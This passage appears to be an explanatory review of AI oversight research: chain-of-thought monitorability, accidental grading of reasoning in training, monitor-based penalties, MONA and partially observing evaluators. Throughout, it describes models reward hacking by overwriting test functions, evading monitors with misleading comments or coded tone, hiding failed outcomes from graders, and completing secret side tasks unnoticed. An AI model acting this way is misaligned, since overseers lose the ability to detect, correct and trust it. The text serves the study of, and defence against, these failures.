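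### What monitorability means

Training against the monitor reduced the agent's *monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Baker and colleagues describe two ways monitoring the reasoning can fail. Here, z stands for the reasoning text and v for the behaviour the monitor is meant to predict, such as whether the agent cheated.

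- The text is *faithful* with respect to v if it contains all the information relevant to predicting v.
- It is *legible* to a monitor M if M can understand and use that information.

If monitor M predicts v accurately from the text z, then z is both faithful and legible to M. If M fails but another monitor succeeds, z contained the information but M could not use it, as when an agent reasons in French and M understands only English. If every monitor tested fails, the cause remains uncertain, because a better monitor might still succeed.

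This definition is more practical than requiring a complete account of how the model reached its answer. The text only needs to be informative about the behaviour in question, so it can be good evidence about cheating on tests but poor evidence about something else. A single monitorability score averages over the behaviours tested, which mattered when OpenAI investigated an accident of its own.

### Pressure without a grader that reads the reasoning

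Training can still put pressure on reasoning that graders don't see. Baker and colleagues used their monitor's alerts to repair faulty training tasks, but they repaired only the faults it had found, so training could still reinforce hacks that it missed. They saw no evidence of this effect but did not rule it out. Anthropic also acts on what its monitors find. To limit the effect, it builds a separate test that reproduces the problem, trains on data that differs from both the test and the monitored cases, and keeps the original monitor out of the process.

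Training on graded outputs can also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both and may carry habits from its replies into its private text. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview sometimes writes text resembling its reasoning in messages to the user. Graders see those messages, and if they prefer pleasant ones, the reasoning may also become more pleasant and reveal fewer secrets. Anthropic presents this as a possibility and has not measured how large the effect is.

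Models can also pick up reasoning habits from earlier models. Early in training, Anthropic has new models imitate transcripts from older ones, which themselves imitated still older ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts used for Mythos Preview also passed through filters that could read the reasoning. Such a filter acts much like a reward, because the new model imitates only the transcripts that the filter accepted.

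Even a standard part of the training algorithm may affect whether an agent's stated reasoning matches what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to anyway. One training run used a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward when the model's text drifts too far from what the original model would have written. The agent's stated reasoning did not match its cheating in that run, but it did in a run without the penalty. One explanation is that the original model would seldom have written openly about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text. Two runs are too few to establish this, and Golechha and colleagues call their work a preliminary investigation.

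### Anthropic's accidents

Anthropic had intended to keep the model's reasoning out of its reward calculations, but a technical error gave the reward code access to it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, operating computers through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the reward code included a preference model, which scores text by how much people are likely to approve of it. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

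*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports earlier lapses. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

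The 8% figure measures how often graders received the reasoning, not how much harm this did. A program that receives the reasoning but checks only a file would give the same reward without it, while a preference model's score might depend on every sentence of it. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, though it thinks some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets is plausible.

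The company's other tests are inconclusive. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. For runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also more capable in general, so the increase can't be attributed to the error. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its results. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but it doesn't show whether the model leaves out facts about its intentions.

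One Redwood Research researcher guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason, and the researcher suspects that spillover from graded outputs matters more. Redwood also notes that Anthropic relies little on monitorability in its case that the models are safe, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood's main worry is that a company that can't reliably keep reasoning away from graders may also fail to carry out other safety measures as planned.

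### Editing the reasoning alone

The simplest way to catch such an error is to look at what the reward code receives. Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random inputs would probably have been enough to find the larger one. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98%.

For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is only about 1%.

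Redwood Research also proposes a test that a computer can run on a large scale. The developer takes a finished run, changes only its reasoning text and has the reward code score it again. If r is the original text and r′ the edited version, the effect on run i is

Eᵢ = R(task, actions, result, r′) − R(task, actions, result, r).

Reward code that never reads the reasoning should give an E of zero. If a model does the grading, the edits have to change the scores more than regrading an unedited run does.

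In the refund desk example, the edit might add the sentence "I will skip the eligibility check" to a run in which the agent skipped it. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and regrading the unedited run changes its score by no more than 0.05, the grader is penalising the admission. The agent may deserve the lower score, but the penalty will still teach it to leave out the sentence. The developer would want the score to fall because the agent skipped the check, whatever the agent wrote.

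The choice of edits matters because a grader may ignore most of the reasoning and react strongly to one rare subject. If that subject appears in 0.1% of runs, a sample of 100 runs has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Adding the subject to ordinary runs avoids this problem, though artificial sentences may affect the grader differently from natural ones. The test can't detect spillover or inherited habits because it examines only the grader.

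### OpenAI's accident

Redwood Research's critique of Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect automatically when graders see the reasoning, ran it on past training and found that some of its own model graders had accidentally been shown it too. This affected several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the grader that saw the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

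OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and shared an early draft of its findings with outside researchers. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) describes two main lines of evidence. First, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Second, the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training, according to a measure OpenAI introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

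The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence makes a large, general effect unlikely, and his remaining doubts were about effects too small or too narrow for either measurement to detect.

The comparison of graders had limited precision. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different instructions. The reviewer thought that such a pair might disagree on 3% of runs, in which case the comparison could miss a 1% disagreement caused by the reasoning. In a very large training run, that could still matter. He guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of the affected 1.5%, this would amount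 to

10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

This may be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines. The calculation assumes that a weak influence on many runs has about the same effect as a strong influence on proportionally fewer. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against that assumption, but said the companies' training teams probably know more.

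The monitorability score could also miss the kind of change that worried the reviewer most. Suppose an agent mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader penalizes only those runs. That would be 15 runs per million overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The agent might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

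OpenAI's experiments on how much pressure it takes to change reasoning address part of this objection. In all but one experiment, the pressure affected more samples than it did in any released model, and the amounts tested were not enough to change the properties under study. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare admissions of bad intentions may disappear sooner, and he wanted experiments that measured them directly.

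He put the chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions at roughly 3%. Even if it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the agent would need to think about the action while carrying it out. But developers would have lost an early warning that the model had the wrong goals, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

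OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but kept some evidence private, including the scale of its training. He considered OpenAI's case reasonable if the missing information supported its account, but "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

### OpenAI's current rule and GPT-6 Astra

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. The guidelines state that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend live monitoring for misaligned actions, with an automatic pause if a run becomes dangerous. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't address habits a model picks up by imitating older models.

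By then, OpenAI had reported in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its predecessors (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

A related measure, *controllability*, is how often a model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request will probably struggle to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases with reasoning 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Across more than 13 models, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most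 scored below 10%.

Six months later, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reported that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These three figures show a steep rise, but the GPT-5.4 figure is not directly comparable because it comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control.

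OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview of Astra that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding came largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade them. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and it produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower count is weaker evidence of good behaviour if any of the flags depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

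OpenAI trained Astra before it published the September guidelines, so Astra's decline doesn't test them. The decline also doesn't show that graders had read Astra's reasoning, because it could have other causes. More capable models may need to write down less of their thinking, and the design of the network can contribute. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before it writes each token. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

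### Whether to shape the reasoning at all

The best evidence for limited shaping comes from early in Baker and colleagues' experiment, when the agent trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly than the agent trained without it, and cheated no more. Developers also have practical reasons to influence the reasoning. Shorter reasoning uses less compute, and reasoning shown to users has to follow the company's rules on harmful content. Some pressure might also help monitors, for instance by keeping the reasoning in a language people understand.

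It is hard to know when to stop training against the monitor. Baker and colleagues could see cheating return because they had built tasks in which a program could detect it. In ordinary training, a developer may have no such check, and the monitor reports the least cheating when it has stopped working. Cheating may also return at different times in different kinds of task, so a stopping point that is safe for one may not be safe for another. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the reasoning free of strong pressure, even if this reduces performance or raises costs. They call this tradeoff the "monitorability tax".

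Some of the aims don't require a grader that reads the reasoning. For example, a second model can summarise the reasoning for users without changing the original text. Baker and colleagues also suggest supervising only part of the reasoning, though they did not test this. The kind of pressure put on the reasoning probably matters too. A program that checks only whether the text is in English can't penalise an admission of cheating, but a general model grader asked to reward clear reasoning might penalise one without anyone intending it.

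Redwood Research warns that a ban on grading reasoning is not enough, since spillover and imitation of older models may do more damage than a small accidental breach of the ban. This is a reason to measure monitorability throughout training, but not to let graders read the reasoning. The ban removes one known source of pressure on the reasoning and keeps it as independent evidence of whether the grader's scores still reflect what the agent is doing.

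## Which safety benefits of process supervision survive?

An AI system trained on results can learn to produce results that only look good. Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for the research organisation Ought (2022), argued that developers should therefore supervise how a system works. One of their examples is an AI that advises a business. Outcome supervision would train it on profits or other long-term measures, so it would learn to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Process supervision would train it on decisions that a human supervisor considers good in advance, after a thorough evaluation. A holistic judgment mixes the two, because the grader examines the process in hindsight.

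### The safety case

Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "avoid every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it", so developers train on measures that stand in for what they want. Ought expects that a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to raise those measures by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. Developers may be able to avoid this if they understand what each part of the system is for and train it to do that. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

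Stuhlmüller and Byun also warned that process-based systems tend to turn into outcome-based ones. A developer can almost always improve a system on one measure by adjusting all its parts together, but the parts then drift from the functions people designed them for. When a holistic score is used as a reward, it puts the same pressure on an agent's steps.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, analysed a different version of the idea, which he had learned from the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky. It works as follows:

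1. The AI thinks for a limited time without access to the outside world.
2. It proposes an action, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small share of proposals, an auditor judges how sensible the action looks before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses that judgment to adjust only the thinking that led to the proposal.

Karnofsky's scheme aims to keep training from reinforcing slightly improper actions that nobody notices. For example, an AI might gain a little influence over someone. If this helps with its task, training reinforces it, and the AI does it again more boldly. Under the scheme, the auditor grades the action before it has any effect, so the benefit never reaches the training signal. The scheme still allows the AI to think for five hours in a way that no human can follow.

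Byrnes agreed that the scheme solves this problem, but he doubted that it achieves much else. The AI would learn to write proposals that look better than they are, and its explanations could gradually turn into manipulation of the auditor. He considered that danger fairly contained and worried more that the AI would acquire long-term aims anyway. To predict what an auditor will approve, it has to form expectations about the future, and an AI that wants certain future results may usually win approval too. Training would then reinforce those aims until they conflicted with the auditor's, and by then it could be too late to correct them.

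Byrnes's strongest objection was that he suspected an advanced AI trained with process supervision might accomplish nothing significant. Suppose an AI that is designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is the one useful question among thousands that sound similar. Or suppose the AI asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't check whether the AI is really unsure. Byrnes was assuming that advanced AI will learn somewhat as human brains do, and he warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

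The safety case combines three claims:

- **Penalising bad means:** developers can discourage a bad method even when it produces the right result.
- **No credit for distant effects:** an action earns nothing for what it makes possible later.
- **Understandable work:** people can follow what the system is doing and why.

Ought's argument relies most on the work being understandable, and Karnofsky's on withholding credit for distant effects. A training method can provide one of these benefits without the others.

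### Penalising bad means

A holistic grader can penalise a silent fault that a final-state check would miss. Whether the penalty changes an agent's behaviour depends on how reliably the grader detects the fault and how the agent adapts. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) tested both in a small coding environment.

One experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, but a deliberate loophole let the model replace that function with its own version. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without safeguards, the model discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models then cheated on 79% of test problems. In another 14%, they solved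 the problem correctly but overwrote the function anyway.

Wong and colleagues then had a monitor read each answer and flag cheating. In some runs, they gave flagged answers a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution. In others, they excluded flagged answers from training. They ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Penalty for flagged answers | Flagged answers ignored |
|---|---|---|
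| Perfect labels from the original tests | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | 0% cheating | One of three runs learned to cheat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reading the answer | Cheating reduced | Two of three runs learned to cheat |

Penalties worked better because they discouraged cheating, whereas ignoring an answer only withheld the reward. Even with perfect labels, ignoring flagged answers did not stop the model from overwriting the function in answers that were also correct. As the model did this more often during training, some cheating returned.

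Claude Haiku's verdicts were only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating, so the model being trained learned to cheat less. Haiku also made many false accusations, and the resulting penalties discouraged sound work, which made the model worse at coding. Across all the monitors, lower accuracy was associated with worse coding. At equal accuracy, penalizing flagged answers reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points more than ignoring them did. With perfect labels, though, models trained with either method coded better than models trained in an environment without the loophole. Wong and colleagues could not explain this result.

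A simple calculation shows when such a penalty is too small. Suppose a correct or successfully faked solution earns 1, a flag costs 1, and honest work is never flagged. If the monitor catches a share c of cheating, a cheating answer earns 1 − c on average. An honest model that solves a share p of the problems earns p. Cheating therefore pays whenever

1 − c > p.

Even when a monitor catches 90% of cheating, cheating still earns more reward on average on problems that the model solves less than 10% of the time without cheating. Doubling the penalty would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.8, but it would also double the damage from each false accusation.

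Wong and colleagues saw some signs that models had learned to evade the monitor. In runs where cheating emerged under the probe or Claude Haiku, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, answers grew much longer, and Claude Haiku was less accurate on long answers. Another model seemed to add misleading comments to its code. There were too few runs to establish that evasion caused the decline.

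The experiment used single answers from a small model with its reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show how well penalties work on long agent runs. Two papers from 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extend the approach to medical conversations in which a model can earn reward through flattery. The results from Wong and colleagues are nevertheless more encouraging than those from Baker and colleagues, whose monitor read only the reasoning and soon caught almost nothing. Changing the wording alone is less likely to fool a monitor that reads the work itself.

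### Credit for distant effects

Penalties help only with faults that a grader can recognise. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studies strategies that a grader might not recognise because they extend over several steps. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an agent earns a high total reward by following an unwanted strategy in which at least two steps were needed for that reward and neither was enough alone. In single-step reward hacking, one unwanted action earns a high reward by itself.

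Suppose the refund agent can write notes in a customer's file. It can either check eligibility or write "eligibility confirmed" without checking. Later it issues the refund. A grader then reads the finished record and takes the note as evidence of a check. When the agent does check, it sometimes finds that the order is ineligible, and the grader gives slightly lower scores to runs that end with a disappointed customer. The values below are illustrative averages.

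| First action | Mark for the action alone, before the refund | Score for the finished run | Adjustment from the mark | Adjustment from the run's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the check | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | −1 |
| Writes the false note | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | +1 |

The whole-run score reinforces the false note in four steps:

1. The agent writes the note, which accomplishes nothing yet.
2. It issues the refund, and the note makes the refund look authorised.
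3. The grader gives the finished run a high score.
4. Training applies that score to every action, including the note.

If an overseer instead scores the note when the agent writes it, and training uses only that score, the later refund can't add to the note's reward. Training doesn't favour the note even in the table's example, where the overseer can't tell it from a real check. An overseer who noticed the missing check would score the note lower, and training would discourage it.

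Step-by-step grading prevents this kind of hacking only if later rewards don't flow back to earlier steps. Suppose the overseer gives the real check 0.8 and the false note 0.2, and training adds a tenth of each mark to the run's final score. The honest run then earns 0.08 + 0.7 = 0.78, and the dishonest one earns 0.02 + 0.9 = 0.92. Training therefore reinforces the false note, even though the overseer gave the real check a higher mark.

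### How MONA works

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action at step i to maximise

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards. MONA maximises only

rᵢ + approvalᵢ,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead, because the overseer rewards actions that look useful for the future. In practice, a developer can split each run into separate one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward and use a standard training algorithm.

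Farquhar and colleagues used causal diagrams to analyse the agent's incentives. Under ordinary training, an agent benefits from influencing every later state and reward. A MONA agent choosing an action benefits only from influencing the immediate result, reward and approval. It still has a reason to mislead the overseer about that action, but not to prepare a deception that would be rewarded only later.

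MONA also addresses a weakness of penalties. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers it can email ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developer adds a penalty. Ordinary training could then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer considers it a useful step.

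### Three tests of MONA

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same rewards within each environment, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's smaller language model at the time, wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a solution. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The solution's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

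After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the gap. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its solution returned the list unchanged. Later it often returned a constant that matched its one repeated test. These solutions earned high rewards but did badly on separate tests that the agent had not written. The MONA agent earned a lower training reward but did better on those tests. It had also tried the hacking strategy during training, but had no incentive to keep it.

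**Deciding on loans.** The agent read an application, summarised it without mentioning nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. Welsh applicants should be accepted and English ones rejected. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

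0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinary agent exceeded this limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh woman who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a favourable debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English woman with the same figures had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change did not affect the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4.

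A holistic grader would have trouble detecting the bias in such a run, even after reading the whole record. The summary never mentions nationality, its warnings are defensible, and the decision follows from the summary. The bias becomes recognisable only when someone compares summaries of applications that differ in nationality alone.

The loan experiment doesn't show that the monitor taught the agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent received a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone, perhaps because Gemini already tended not to mention it. Part of the strategy also needed little coordination between the two steps. Early in training, an unchanged copy of Gemini could act on the biased tone almost as well as the trained agent. Later in training, the agent learned a code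 that it could read better than the copy could.

In a small grid world, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for a second reward. An agent trained with MONA completed the task as intended, while agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers started from an agent that always blocked the camera, training it with MONA also removed that behavior.

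This last success depended on unusually good supervision. The approval was calculated from an agent that already behaved perfectly, sometimes with random errors added, and real overseers don't have such an agent to consult. The language-model tests had only two steps each, so none of the three experiments shows how MONA would perform on a realistic run of fifty actions. A fourth environment, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the lasting collusion the researchers expected.

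### What MONA costs

MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand in advance. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a mistake until its value became clear. A MONA overseer would probably have given it a low mark. A holistic grader who knew that AlphaGo had won could have rewarded it, and this ability to learn from results is the main advantage of judging after the run.

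How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval correctly predicts the future reward of the best possible agent, MONA finds the best strategy. If it predicts the future reward of a particular expert, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. In the grid world, when the approval had more random error, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, which made it more likely to block the camera. A developer can choose a horizon between one step and the full run, but has to accept some risk of both weaker performance and behavior like blocking the camera.

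An overseer could improve these predictions by watching what happens next, but this can bring the problem back. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by whether a fixed model made the rewarded decision after reading it. The agent was still trained on one step at a time, yet it learned to signal nationality to the fixed model. The companion post, *MONA*, therefore warns against deriving step rewards from results.

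Graders that judge each step in hindsight, as *DENSE* does, can produce such rewards. Such a grader may credit the false eligibility note for making the later refund look proper. To get MONA's protection while using a grader that normally reads whole runs, a developer would have to end the record at each action and ask for a separate mark. The grader would then lose the evidence from later steps.

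Farquhar and colleagues rank several sources of approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer rewards only actions that would help them finish the task themselves, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. In a looser version, the overseer judges how useful the action would be if the agent continued, and so can approve a plan too hard for a person to execute. The overseer could also consult expert forecasters, but they might learn to recognise the coded nationality and predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating.

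MONA also doesn't prevent bad actions that pay off immediately, such as hard-coding the answers to the current tests. The overseer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge. Even then, an agent can stumble on a long-term hack if the hack's first step happens to look good for other reasons. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA, because they considered it unnecessary for the AI systems of the time, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

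### Can people still follow the work?

Holistic judgment encourages understandable work only indirectly. A strict grader can reject a run that it can't follow, which gives the agent a reason to work more clearly. But a grader that trusts the agent's account rewards a convincing explanation whether or not it's accurate. The loan summaries, for example, were easy to read but concealed what determined the decision.

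MONA helps make an agent's actions understandable, because an action earns approval only if the overseer sees why it would help, but it doesn't do the same for the agent's thinking. Byrnes points out that each proposed step is itself the outcome of a process that nobody may be able to inspect, so whether a method counts as process supervision depends on the level of detail considered. Ought's answer was to divide the work into small tasks and limit the opaque computation within each. Byrnes accepts that tight limits might reduce the danger, but doubts that such a system could do much useful work.

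Letting the grader read the agent's reasoning doesn't solve this, since a reward based on that text can damage monitorability.

### Graders who see only part of the run

A grader can apply the right standard and still reward the wrong run if it doesn't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this problem for human evaluators, assuming that they form beliefs about the hidden parts of a run and judge the run by its expected value under those beliefs.

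Write G for the true value of a run and Ĝ for the value that the evaluator expects after seeing part of it. The evaluator can make two kinds of error:

overestimation = max(0, Ĝ − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − Ĝ).

Averaged over an agent's runs, these give

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent's behaviour with some reference behaviour:

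- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the agent more than the reference, and the agent's apparent value is higher.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the agent less than the reference, but the agent's true value is lower. The agent has spent too much effort on making a good impression.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Training on the evaluator's judgments raises the apparent value, whatever the cause.

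The refund desk can produce both. In the first pair of rows below, a payment fails in one run out of five. A completed refund is worth 10, a failed payment that the agent reports is worth 4 because a colleague can fix it, and a failed payment that the agent hides is worth 0. The evaluator doesn't see the payment system and assumes that a refund went through unless the agent reports a problem. In the second pair, the agent always checks eligibility, but the evaluator sees the check only if the agent describes it. A checked refund is worth 10 and an unchecked one 4. If the agent doesn't mention a check, the evaluator considers both equally likely and expects a value of 7. A long description of the check wastes the customer's time and lowers the run's value by 1.

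| Behaviour | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failed payments | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Hides failed payments | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks eligibility without describing it | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Checks eligibility and describes it at length | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

An agent that hides failed payments shows deceptive inflation compared with one that reports them, and an agent that describes the check at length shows overjustification compared with one that makes it quietly. In both pairs, training on the evaluator's judgment would reinforce the worse behaviour.

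The equation also shows why at least one of the two failures must occur. If an agent looks better than the best possible agent but does worse, the evaluator must overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

In 2017, OpenAI described a real example of inflation when it announced the work by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so people watching the video thought it had succeeded. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Grading each movement separately would not have solved this, because every evaluator using that camera would have had the same misleading view. A program that read the object's position in the simulator could have detected that the robot hadn't lifted it.

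Holistic graders face the same problem when they receive selected screenshots or rely on the agent's report. Giving them the complete record helps only if it includes evidence the agent can't control, such as the payment system's log. Lang and colleagues also studied whether a developer who knows what evaluators can see could correct for what they miss. They found that this sometimes recovers the evaluators' true preferences, but in other cases the feedback fits several sets of preferences, and more feedback can't determine which is right.

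### What each kind of grading keeps

The table assumes the developer uses each kind of grading as a training reward. In "step-by-step approval", an overseer scores each step without seeing later results, and no credit passes back from later steps.

| Property | Final-state check | Holistic judgment | Step-by-step approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises bad means | Lost, unless the bad step changes the final state | Kept, if the grader notices the fault and the penalty outweighs the gain | Kept, if the overseer recognises the fault when it happens |
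| Gives no credit for distant effects | Lost, if training applies the result to earlier actions | Lost, if training applies the score to earlier actions | Kept, as long as no mark depends on what happened later |
| Keeps the work understandable | Lost, unless something else in training encourages clear work | Weakened; depends on the grader rejecting what it can't follow | Kept for actions if the steps are small enough to judge, but not for the thinking behind them |
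| Resists misleading appearances | Kept, if the check reads the true state and the agent can't tamper with it | Weakened; depends on evidence that the agent doesn't control | Weakened; depends on the same kind of evidence at each step |
| Rewards good plans that nobody foresaw | Kept, if the check measures the result correctly | Kept, if the grader can recognise success afterwards | Weakened; depends on the overseer seeing the plan's value in advance |
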